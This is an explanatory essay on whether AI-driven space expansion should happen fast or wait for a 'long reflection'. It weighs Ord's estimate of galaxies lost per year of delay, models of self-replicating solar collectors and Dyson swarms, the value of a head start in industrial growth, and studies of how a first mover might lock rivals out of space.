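# Whether the choice between fast space expansion and delay matters for AI strategy today

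## The dispute over expansion and why its timing might matter now

Space expansion is the spread of industry, and perhaps of civilization, from Earth into the rest of the solar system and then to other stars and galaxies. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced AI could bring it within decades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a hundred years of technological progress could happen in less than ten. They expect an intelligence explosion (very fast AI progress caused by AI doing AI research) and an accompanying industrial explosion, in which robots and AI build more robots, factories and power plants, and physical production grows very fast. Large-scale industry in space would then become feasible,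 followed soon afterwards by probes, which are uncrewed spacecraft able to reach another star system and start building there.

People disagree about whether civilization should expand into space as soon as it can, and some want it to settle its values first. Almost every past society did things that later generations found appalling, and there is little reason to think ours is an exception. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favor of waiting, points out that settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers today might spread factory farming. Even well-meaning people could go badly wrong, because respectable moral theories disagree about what a good universe would contain. If the value of a population is its total welfare, enormous numbers of barely happy minds could make an excellent future. On "critical level" theories, in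 which every life below some threshold of welfare lowers the total, the same future could be worse than an empty universe.

The other side wants expansion to begin early and move fast. A civilization confined to one planet could die out before it has done the reflecting it planned. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, observes that independent settlements across many planets and stars would make a civilization much more robust to disasters, much as a species outlives its members, though he does not favor haste himself. A reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* argued that any step in an argument may be wrong, so a long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against experience probably contains a mistake, in morality as in anything else. On that view, people should reflect while they expand, and reflection should not delay expansion by much. The two sides disagree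 mostly about the order of reflection and expansion, since few people who favor speed deny that values matter.

### The long reflection and lock-in

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection, a period in which a secure civilization works out its values before taking irreversible steps. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on the risks that could destroy humanity's prospects, rejects "a grand strategy of haste" towards the galaxies. He instead proposes three phases, in a passage quoted by *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and finally tries to achieve its potential. Ord asks for enough confidence about the broad shape of the goal before each bold step that might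 prove permanent, but he does not ask civilization to finish moral philosophy before it does anything.

Estimates of the time required vary widely. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with MacAskill, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), gives hundreds or thousands of years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*, he suggests perhaps tens of thousands. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects figures from "centuries (or more)" up to a million years. These are best read as claims about how long a wait would be worthwhile, since nobody has a method for predicting how long ethical questions will take to resolve. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that freezing progress for a thousand years is untenable, and reports that Ord never meant his proposal to be so exact. With AI doing much of the thinking, a few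 years might achieve more than people alone could in a millennium. MacAskill has since introduced a broader idea, viatopia, which *Why viatopia is important* defines as a state of the world in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes".

The proposal is meant to prevent lock-in, where something such as a set of rulers, rules or values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill, talking to Fridman, gives spreading to the stars as an example of a "drastic lock in" action. He and Moorhouse describe several ways lock-in could happen. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their texts unchanged, and AI might let a regime copy its officials and soldiers just as faithfully. Star systems also seem easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever reaches a system first could hold it indefinitely, and the first division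 of the stars might be permanent.

### What a year of delay costs

Waiting seems to do little harm because the reachable universe shrinks slowly. The space between distant groups of galaxies is stretching, and in the standard model of cosmology the stretching is accelerating. Light that leaves Earth today can therefore never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The sphere inside that limit, which Ord calls the affectable universe, holds about 20 billion galaxies.

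His estimate of the yearly loss is about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies, and a short calculation shows where such a number comes from. Light that sets out a year later loses a year of travel, so the radius of the sphere shrinks by about one light-year (measured at today's distances between galaxies). The volume of a sphere goes with the cube of its radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

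3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion per year

Slower ships reach a smaller sphere, but that sphere shrinks at nearly the same proportional rate, and Ord finds similar results for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Some people in the debate round the loss up to a billionth a year, about five times his figure, but the argument holds with either figure.

If civilization delays expansion by 1,000 years, it loses one part in 5 million (0.00002%) of what it could have reached, at a rate of one part in 5 billion a year. That is some 3,000 galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. The table lists this example with the longer delays for which Ord gives figures.

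| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | about 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Three thousand galaxies is a strange thing to call cheap. Ord's answer is that the relative loss is what matters for most purposes, because anything that improves the whole enterprise improves it in every galaxy at once. Suppose that the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies reached, that expansion starting now has a chance *p* of turning out well, and that expansion after a wait of *T* years has a chance *q*. Waiting is then the better bet whenever

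*q* × (1 − *T* ÷ 5 billion) > *p*

With *p* at 50% and *T* at 1,000 years, *q* only has to exceed 50.00001%. If a thousand years of thought improved the odds by just 0.01 percentage points, the gain would be about a thousand times the loss.

But by the same formula, a one-in-5-million chance that civilization destroys itself during those thousand years would be as bad as losing all those galaxies, and the real chance could easily be far higher. Values might also drift over so long a time. Ord raises drift as a problem for any civilization that lasts, but thinks it unclear whether the change would generally be for better or worse. So the choice depends on whether reflection would improve the outcome and whether civilization could survive the wait, and hardly ever on the receding galaxies. The need to survive the wait is presumably why Ord wants existential security first.

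He also warns that the standard model of cosmology is not settled, and that the whole analysis would need to be redone if a later model did not include accelerating expansion.

### Why the decision may not wait

If a thousand-year delay would lose so little, people alive now could seemingly concentrate on surviving and leave the choice between expanding and waiting to a later, wiser generation. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a general version of this idea, in which humanity makes superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) safe and then hands it the remaining problems. They accept this reasoning for some problems but argue that it fails when a problem arrives before safe superintelligence is available to help, or when the chance to solve it closes early. They include space governance in the second group.

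The Forum's *Long reflection* entry summarizes an older objection to this sequence of phases. Critics say that reaching existential security will itself require decisions about space colonization, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which were supposed to be left for the long reflection. If they are right, civilization will have to make some of these decisions before it is safe.

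The loss of one part in 5 billion per year also assumes that everyone waits. An actor that waits while others expand might lose nearly everything the others can take and hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, about one for each galaxy they count as reachable, is less than the Sun emits in a minute. They leave practical engineering aside, and the real energy requirement would surely be higher. Still, the calculation suggests that the race, if there is one, could be short. Delay might not happen even if everyone favoured it, because waiting can be ruinous for each actor although civilization as a whole would lose almost nothing.

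Three kinds of early decision could rule out waiting, and they need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an industry that collected even a small part of the rest could be far larger than all industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the growth of Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and kept much of the gain through several changes of regime. A state or company that was first to take the solar system's resources might make a similarly lasting gain without fighting anyone, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. This could give it a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others if it chooses. Such an actor might still hold a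 long reflection, but others could take part only if it let them.

Someone may decide who can send probes to other stars, or anyone able to send them may be free to do so. In the second case, a single impatient group can end the wait for everyone else, since later craft would struggle to overtake a probe already moving at close to the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody sends settling probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without wide approval, so that people could use superintelligence to think about how to govern settlement before it starts.

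Self-replicating industry is machinery that can make all or nearly all of the parts for copies of itself. The builders of the first such industry will give it some purpose, such as selling power, earning a return or holding territory for a government, and that purpose may carry over from each generation of machines to the next. Choosing the purpose could be the earliest of the decisions and the least noticed, because at the time it would look like an ordinary engineering specification or contract clause.

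The decisions also affect one another. A treaty on launches does little to constrain an actor that already controls most of the energy in the solar system, and dividing the asteroids evenly will not preserve much choice if every owner's machinery is programmed to keep growing.

### Choosing expansion and drifting into it

These decisions can add up to expansion even if each is made for its own local reasons. Civilization chooses to expand when people with the authority to refuse consider the alternatives, understand that the step may be permanent, and go ahead. If expansion happens without anyone ever doing this, civilization has drifted into it.

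A hypothetical case shows how expansion could begin without anyone deciding whether it should. A regulator approves a plant that builds solar collectors from asteroid metal, because the plant is safe and the power is useful. The company later gets permission for the plant to make its own spare parts, then whole new plants. Because investors want growth, the company programs the machinery to favour it. Twenty years later, the company could launch probes at a thousand stars, and no government is strong enough to stop it. Each approval was defensible, but nobody was asked whether humanity should settle the galaxy. *For A Deep Reflection* warns against transforming the universe through "the accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors", and MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear early choices that are made without reflection and are hard to reverse.

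A hurried vote to expand would still be a choice, though it could be a bad one. Humanity could also drift into staying home, just as it could drift into expanding, if a temporary ban stayed in place because no one remembered to lift it or some party always had a reason to extend it. The case for a long reflection is an argument against drifting into either outcome.

Timing could matter because some bargains are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing in advance to share power after superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood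 almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

People who accept Ord's arithmetic can still disagree about whether it calls for action soon. Some think early growth in the solar system could settle the matter, because a modest head start in self-replicating industry could grow into control of most available resources. Others expect the outcome to be decided on Earth by whoever controls advanced AI there, or to stay open long after the first factories are launched into space. A third group would make no commitments now, because rules written in ignorance can also lock in outcomes and later decision-makers should have better advice. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, expects strong global coordination before anyone settles other stars. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among its ways of keeping options open, which would partly answer the third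 group's objection if the commitments did expire.

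## The view that early growth in the solar system could settle the question

If a head start in space industry gave one owner most of the solar system's energy and materials, that owner could decide whether and when anyone leaves for other stars. The industrial race for that control could be over within a few decades of the first self-replicating factory.

### How a technological lead could become a material one

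MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia's expansion to illustrate the argument that a brief technological lead could compound. The leader would build industry from resources nobody owns yet, then use that industry to reach more of them. Its rivals would learn to build the same machines a few years later, but by then the leader would have far more of them and occupy the best sites. Unlike Russia, it would not have to defeat any inhabitants, because nobody lives on the asteroids.

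MacAskill and Moorhouse add two reasons why latecomers might not catch up. A leader could put huge solar farms in places that belong to no one, such as the high seas or space, and rivals would struggle to remove them even where the law was unclear. Growth might also speed up as an economy gets larger. A small lead would then grow in proportion as well as in absolute size, even if every country were on the same path.

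Heat is one reason to expect this growth to leave Earth, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That much power is roughly 5,000 times what humanity uses now, or about 12 doublings. Solar collectors in space can radiate their heat without warming Earth.

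The leader could well be a company. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, compares today's space firms with the European East India Companies and argues that firms on a frontier can build up concentrated market power and exploit legal ambiguity. The comparison is also partly reassuring, because the British government was able to take over the English company's territories in 1858. It could do so because the state was much stronger than the company, and there might be no state stronger than a company with most of the solar system's energy.

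### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone may gain control of Earth's resources through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the competition moves to the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, to the galaxy. The second stage therefore matters only if humanity survives, no AI or small group has taken over, and people are not all following the advice of a benevolent superintelligence. Stone guesses that the Earth stage accounts for about 70% of what determines the long-term future, the Sun stage for about 30%, and the galaxy stage for almost nothing.

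The prize in the second stage is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its energy. Stone thinks someone could start building one between 2035 and 2060, depending mostly on when advanced AI arrives. He expects a swarm to grow out of a space economy that needs power, but he worries about an actor building one deliberately and fast.

To show why the Sun matters more than the stars, Stone imagines two rivals around 2040. One sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to mine its asteroids and build a swarm there. The other stays home and builds a swarm around the Sun. The first rival has no swarm to power its launch, so it must use rockets or a comparatively weak array of lasers pushing a sail. If the spacecraft also needs lasers to slow down, the second rival can block the beam, and the craft flies past its target. Meanwhile,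 the second rival's swarm gives it enough energy to launch spacecraft to thousands of stars.

Some numbers help to test this. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate what it would take to send self-copying machines to other galaxies, and treat 500 tons as a cautious upper limit for such a machine. Suppose it brakes with the nuclear fission rocket they describe. Launching it at 5% of the speed of light would take about 2 × 10²⁰ joules, or four months of humanity's present energy use, and it would reach Alpha Centauri in some 87 years. At half the speed of light the trip takes about nine years, but the craft needs vastly more fuel for braking, so the launch takes about 8 × 10²⁷ joules. That is 14 million years of humanity's present energy use, or about a minute of a complete swarm's output. (Real launchers would waste some energy in both cases.)

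So a craft can leave the solar system without a swarm. A swarm allows faster travel, and its owner could set out more than 75 years after the slow craft and still arrive first. This advantage shrinks if the machines can be very light. Armstrong and Sandberg's preferred design weighs 30 grams, and sending a whole craft carrying it at half the speed of light would take only about as much energy as humanity uses in ten months. In that case, the swarm's owner could keep control of launches only by stopping them by force.

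### How collectors build more collectors

Growth happens in a loop. Machines mine and refine rock, make it into solar collectors and put them in orbit. The collectors send back power for more mining, which provides material for more collectors. Nearly everything else in this view depends on the doubling time, which is how long the stock of collectors takes to double.

Armstrong and Sandberg worked through a version that takes the planet Mercury apart. Their paper is about why nobody has seen any aliens, and they wanted to show that a civilization could do this, rather than to predict that ours will. The model rests on five assumptions:

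- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power at Mercury.
- The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power throws material into space, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn material into collectors and move them to the right orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

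One square kilometer of panels at Mercury's distance then delivers about 3 billion watts. Each kilogram of material needs about 9 million joules to escape the planet, so a tenth of that power lifts about 33 kilograms per second. That comes to a million tons a year, half of which is enough for more than 130 square kilometers of new collectors. The new collectors take five years to arrive, but after that each square kilometer supplies the energy for about 130 more every year. Armstrong and Sandberg find that all of Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and that most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

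The model's average doubling time is between seven and eight months. The five-year delay is easy to mistake for the doubling time, as Stone did in a reply to a reader. Going from one square kilometer to a swarm that covers the whole sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance takes about 55 doublings, which would take 275 years at five years each. The model finishes in 31 years, or 36 if the last collectors also need five years to reach their places. The final years of the model also fit the shorter doubling time, since 98% of the material moves in the last four years with a doubling every eight months, compared with less than half with a doubling every five years.

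Stone thinks the disassembly of Mercury is unlikely and prefers asteroids, especially those rich in metal or silicates. Asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome, and they are cold and scattered. He estimates that building a swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. When Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who posts as kokotajlod, asked where that range came from, Stone said he had rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model and varied the source of material, distance from the Sun, refining cost and construction time. He has not published the result, partly because it was unfinished and partly because he was unsure whether it was safe to argue that swarms are easier to build than people think. He asked readers to treat the range as his subjective opinion.

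He also says the asteroids hold more than enough material, but whether they do depends on the collectors' design. The asteroid belt has between 1% and 2% of the mass that Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would use, but those collectors average about half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg also describe a film a thousandth of a millimeter thick, stretched over struts. An iron film that thin would use about a seventh of the belt's mass, not counting the struts.

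Other models give very different growth rates. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, describes a factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid. Its four parts, for power, materials, assembly and transport, grow together. After about 50 doublings, the factory would produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts, a little under 1% of the Sun's output. That would take about four years if it doubled every month and about 250 years if it doubled every five years.

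*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm that machines on Mars build and launch. If 99% of the swarm's power is reinvested in building more of it, the swarm can supply between 10 and 100 trillion watts after about 45 years, comparable with what humanity uses today. At 30%, exponential growth starts only after 115 years, and at 10% it does not start within the 125 years of the simulation. An owner who sells most of the power could therefore fall far behind one who sells almost none, so a race would favor the owners who care least about using the energy for anything except growth.

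### How much energy is at stake

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. Comparisons in this debate often omit whether the baseline is the sunlight reaching Earth or human energy use, although the two differ by a factor of nearly 10,000.

A swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light would receive 3.8 × 10²³ watts. At Armstrong and Sandberg's one-third efficiency, it would deliver about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, which is 7 billion times humanity's present energy use and some 700,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth. Stone writes that such a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, which is a tenth of the first figure and doesn't match the second either. Correcting it to 7 billion helps his argument. He is right that reaching 0.1% takes at least 80% of the time needed to build a full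 swarm, because only ten of the 55 doublings remain.

A swarm this small would hardly dim the sunlight on Earth, but a complete one at Mercury's distance would block it completely unless the builders left a gap, which would take up less than 1% of the swarm's area. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that a leader could pull ahead without making anyone poorer therefore holds for the early years. After that, it would depend on the goodwill of the swarm's owner.

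### What a head start is worth

Suppose two rivals begin with industries of the same size and grow at the same rate, with a doubling time of *d*. One starts *L* years before the other. By the time the second begins, the first has already doubled *L* ÷ *d* times, so it is larger by a factor of

2^(*L* ÷ *d*)

The ratio then stays the same for as long as both keep growing. The table gives the ratio for doubling times of five years, about eight months (as in the Mercury model), and one month. The third column is for the case where the two rivals, one year apart, keep growing until together they have used up everything.

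| Doubling time | Leader's size, one-year lead | Leader's final share, one-year lead | Leader's size, four-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times the rival's | 53% | 1.7 times the rival's |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 74% | 64 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% | about 280 trillion times |

A one-year lead hardly matters if industry doubles every five years, but it is nearly decisive if industry doubles every month. Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses monthly doubling as an illustration, in which the leader's robots could already be on the Moon and all the asteroids by the time rivals a year behind have the technology. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he expects output to double every few months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range from every few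 years to every few months, based on how fast people now build factories and robots, and notes that living things can double in days or weeks.

Stone estimates the cost of catching up in dollars. He calculates that a leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of the loop, and about 150 times after five. Those multiples imply a doubling time of about eight months. If the leader had started with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to draw level. Many governments could find $40 billion, but manufacturing and launching that much hardware takes time, and the leader's collector area would keep doubling while they did it. After ten years, catching up would cost about $16 trillion.

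The starting sum of $500 million is only an example, and nobody has shown that so little money could start the loop. kokotajlod also objected that rivals would not let a gap open, because everyone with self-replicating technology would know that a year's delay could be decisive. Stone replied that a lead could still come about if a company already had mines and factories in space, if other countries were too busy competing to survive on Earth, if one actor made an enormous investment that others would not consider, or if a builder worked slowly and in secret. He thinks such a builder might pass for an asteroid miner, since thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be nearly invisible to telescopes, but he gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long.

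The formula also assumes that both rivals double at the same rate, and over 55 doublings small differences add up. If the leader's industry doubles every eight months, a rival that starts a year later but has a doubling time one week shorter catches up at about the time the swarm is complete. If the rival's industry doubles every six months, it catches up four years after the leader started. A latecomer that can copy the leader's designs and improve them slightly could therefore win a slow race. Catching up is much harder in a fast race, because if the leader's industry doubles every month, the rival would need a doubling time more than a fifth shorter to close a one-year gap before the swarm is complete. Accelerating growth would favor the leader, since a bigger industry would also improve faster.

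### When a lead becomes permanent

A ratio of 4,096 to one does not by itself shut anyone out. While unclaimed material and sunlight remain, a rival one year behind reaches each size a year after the leader did. If the leader stopped growing at some limit of its own, the rival would catch up a year later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader's claims keep latecomers out and the resources run out while it is still ahead. An agreement that reserved a share of the asteroids for latecomers would make this step of the argument fail, if someone could enforce it against a much larger industry.

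Part of the exclusion is physical, since nobody can mine an asteroid that someone else has already turned into collectors. Sunlight is harder to hold, because a rival can build closer to the Sun and shade the leader's collectors. Stone expects this to lead to a race toward tighter orbits, ending where collectors can no longer shed their heat, and he thinks the actor with the best design might then win everything. He takes this as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun stably, but it also weakens the first mover's position. At half the distance from the Sun, a swarm needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same light, so unless the leader stopped it, a latecomer with better materials could take the leader's energy using a fraction of the metal.

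Stopping it would require force or a credible threat of force. Stone suggests lasers and kinetic missiles but concedes that it is unclear exactly how a leader would use them. Shulman argues that the gap in industrial equipment would prevent rivals from dislodging the leader's robots by force, so the gap could last indefinitely. Moorhouse also describes lock-out, in which one actor keeps others from reaching space or raises their cost of doing so. A leader could take a great deal without violence, but it probably could not keep everything without at least being able to use force. Its material lead is more secure against a rival a thousand times smaller than against one that is half its size, so the doubling time matters here as well.

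If all of this holds, people who fear losing the race will use their computing power and energy to grow faster, leaving little for working out what the growth is for. They may also launch probes as soon as they can. A single winner would be free to stop and think, but Stone expects that a lone actor in control of the future would probably do something awful with it. He does not think anyone can prevent power over the long-term future from forming, so he cares most about who ends up with it and how openly they decide.

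### Technical objections

Stone says that Armstrong and Sandberg do not account for refining materials and building infrastructure. The point about refining is not quite right. Only a tenth of the power in their model goes to lifting material, which leaves about 80 million joules per kilogram for processing and losses, and smelting aluminum on Earth takes roughly 50 million. The point about infrastructure is a better objection. Every collector needs mines, furnaces and launchers, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that these multiply as fast as the power supply does. Growth is far slower in the Mars model, where the launchers have to be built along the way.

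Heat is a serious problem for the Mercury model. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool the planet's core, though they suggest that the project could use the core's heat. Getting rid of heat in the last four years looks harder, because nearly all of the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed just to lift Mercury's material would be used then. If the launchers also released a tenth of that amount as waste heat on the ground, the surface would have to glow at about 4,000 degrees Celsius to get rid of it, well above the boiling point of iron. The builders would need enormous radiators, or they would have to break the planet into pieces or go much more slowly.

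This objection mostly changes the estimated completion date. Moving the first 0.1% of Mercury in four years with the same losses would heat the surface to around 600 degrees, somewhat hotter than its day side is now, and machines might be able to work at that temperature. By then the leader would have billions of times humanity's present energy. kokotajlod estimates that a billion-kilogram colony doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. He admits that he ignores heat, and suggests that builders could avoid the problem by mining many cold asteroids.

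Scarce ingredients might slow the loop much earlier. Stone expects the tightest limit to be something like a rare material for onboard computers, or argon for the thrusters that move collectors into place. If the machines can make 99% of their own mass and must import the rest from Earth, a million-ton industry needs 10,000 tons of imports to double. Ten doublings later, it needs about 10 million tons to double again. Unless the industry learned to make the imported parts itself, it would grow only as fast as Earth could supply them, and whoever controlled the supply could stop its growth.

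Another reader objected that most of the required technology does not exist, and compared the people now working on it to a medieval blacksmith facing a modern battery factory. Groups that study mining in space or beaming power to Earth are small, separate and short of money. The reader thought that only a joint effort bigger than the Apollo program could develop the technology quickly, and that nobody could keep such an effort secret. The reader also doubted that any single actor could hold the solar system permanently, because it is hard to send power and data between planets and to protect machines from radiation.

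Advanced AI is supposed to close this gap, and if it can do a century of engineering in a decade, the objection is much weaker. But the models cannot show that it will. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task and copy anything found in nature, and they expect self-replicating machines and AI within "the next few millennia". Their 31 years begin only once that technology exists. They also cite a detailed 1980 design for a self-replicating space probe that, under very cautious assumptions, would need 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel so slowly. Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself in space, so estimates of the doubling time range from weeks to centuries.

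## The view that the outcome is decided on Earth or stays open

Early moves in space would settle little if somebody had already won on Earth, or if those who fell behind in space could still catch up. Researchers at Forethought have argued for each possibility. Stone, one of these researchers, has since co-written a study of how a leader might shut rivals out of space. He and his co-authors think it more likely than not that others could close the leader's lead.

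### Outgrowing the world without leaving it

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* whether a country could dominate simply by growing. His argument rests on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Advanced AI could cause this, because a larger economy could pay for more computers and robots, which would do research that makes the economy grow faster. Davidson argues that with such growth, a country that starts with more than half of the world's resources and does not trade would gain a growing share of world output.

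Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with 60% of world output would keep 60%. But suppose that an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its size quadruples. For an economy of size *Y*, that means

d*Y*/d*t* = *k* × *Y*^1.5

The quantity 1 ÷ √*Y* then falls at the same steady rate in every economy, so the gap between the leader's value and everyone else's never changes. The table shows what this rule implies for a leader that starts with 60 units of output while the rest of the world has 40.

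| Doublings of the leader's output | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 3 | 480 | 179 | 73% |
| 6 | 3,840 | 491 | 89% |
| 10 | 61,440 | 916 | 98.5% |

The rest of the world gets richer throughout, and the leader takes nothing from it.

The threshold of one half comes from treating everyone else as a single economy that trades and shares ideas internally. A leader that started with 40 units against 60 would lose ground by the same arithmetic. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so for now it would need allies, or its rivals would have to fail to cooperate. That might change if computing power comes to determine output, because a country could then pass one half without having seemed close to it. In a summary on Forethought's *Our research* page, Avi Parrack argues that the main American advantage over China is having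 about nine times as much computing power for AI.

Davidson's other condition, that the leader doesn't trade with the rest of the world, is harder to meet. Trade would give other countries some of the leader's machines and ideas, so the gap would grow more slowly or close. Refusing to trade would hurt the leader, since no country today makes advanced computer chips without foreign equipment and materials. A leader could probably cut itself off without much harm only once its robots could replace its imports. If it promised before then to keep trading, and kept that promise afterwards, one of the argument's conditions would not hold.

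Earth seems to have enough room for most of this growth. If energy use rises in step with output, the world would use about 43 times as much energy after the sixth doubling in the table as it did at the start. Starting from today's energy use, the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly a degree. By the tenth doubling, the world would use more than 600 times as much energy, and the warming would be well over ten degrees. Solar power would add less heat, because most of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Under these assumptions, a leader could reach about nine-tenths of world output before heat gave it a strong reason to move industry into space.

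A leader with nine-tenths of world output would not necessarily dominate its rivals. Russia has about 2% of world output today, and its nuclear weapons still prevent anyone from dictating to it. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would also need technology that made its rivals' weapons useless, or rivals that gave in without a fight. Superintelligence might provide such technology, but the growth argument alone does not show that it would.

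In a comment, Davidson applied his argument to Stone's three stages. He could not tell whether anything about settling the solar system gave the first mover a special advantage, or whether Stone was describing superexponential growth in a new place. He guessed that Earth has so many orders of magnitude of growth left that a leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage "without even going to space". If so, he thought it was unclear how much the Sun stage added. He said he might be wrong.

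Stone agreed that the two threats were similar but suggested several ways space might differ. A leader might shut others out of space, or reach resources first and defend them. It might also start an industrial explosion in space before anyone else, which would benefit it later, once growth slowed on Earth but not in space. He thought it possible that the Sun stage matters very little.

Kokotajlo's objection to Stone supports the same conclusion as Davidson's. Technology that could fill space with self-replicating industry would presumably work on Earth too, so he thinks the measure to track is total economic strength rather than the number of solar collectors. Stone answered that a country far behind on Earth could put all its resources into a Dyson swarm and overtake the leader. But he conceded that he would be scared if he had a Dyson swarm and only human-level AI while someone on Earth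 had superintelligence.

If Davidson is right, rules about asteroids would matter little, but the dispute over expansion could be settled even sooner, because whoever outgrew the rest of the world economically would decide when anyone left Earth. Action would still be urgent, and it would have to address computing power, trade and control of AI.

### Raising the price of entry

The other reason to discount early moves in space is that a lead there might not last. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (30 October 2026), Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse examine lock-out, the most concrete way they can think of to make a lead last. In soft lock-out, the first mover captures scarce assets that have no good substitute and denies them to rivals, who then have to pay more to enter the space industry. In hard lock-out, it uses force to stop them from reaching space at all.

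The study considers two main routes to soft lock-out. The first mover could fill useful bands of orbit with data centers or claim the best sites on the Moon. These orbits and sites are scarce for physical reasons. A satellite in a Sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight, which suits a data center. A few ridges near the Moon's poles are sunlit for most of the year and lie close to dark craters that probably hold ice.

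Stone and colleagues estimate that these tactics could add $49–73 billion to a latecomer's cost of building a comparable presence in space, or 5–7% of a total of about $1 trillion. They consider this small given the stakes and conclude that soft lock-out falls far short of keeping later entrants out.

The length of this small delay depends on how fast the latecomer's industry doubles. A latecomer that pays 6% more for its first machines can buy slightly fewer of them, which sets it back by less than a tenth of a doubling. That is under three weeks if its industry doubles every eight months, and about five months if it doubles every five years. The delay would be longer if the premium recurred at every doubling, but an industry spreading among the asteroids has little use for crowded orbits around Earth.

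According to Forethought's summary of their work, Parrack and Moorhouse think data centers in orbit are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030, although very cheap launches could eventually make orbital solar power cheaper than any energy source on Earth.

### Shooting down rockets

Moorhouse had earlier considered a cruder way to close space, by filling the orbits around Earth with debris. Suppose a rocket meets seven pieces of debris on average as it climbs, and any collision destroys it. Its chance of getting through is *e*^−7, or about 1 in 1,100, so a rival needs about 760 launches for an even chance that at least one survives. If the average rises to 15 pieces, the rival needs more than two million. But a rocket crosses the low orbits in about ten minutes, while a satellite stays there for years, so Moorhouse estimated that blocking launches would take about 500 times as much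 debris as making it unworkable to keep a satellite in low orbit for a year. Shielding would also help the rival. He concluded that debris mattered much less than he had first thought, but that better ways to block launches might exist. One reader suggested a grid of satellites armed with lasers or interceptors.

The 2026 study analyzes the use of interceptors, small guided weapons that the leader puts into low orbit by the thousands. When sensors detect a rival's rocket taking off, an interceptor close enough to reach it dives and destroys it by collision. Meanwhile, the leader keeps launching its own rockets and building its industry. The United States is the leader most likely to try this. SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's large Starship rocket is flying, according to the notes for Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi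 Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode.

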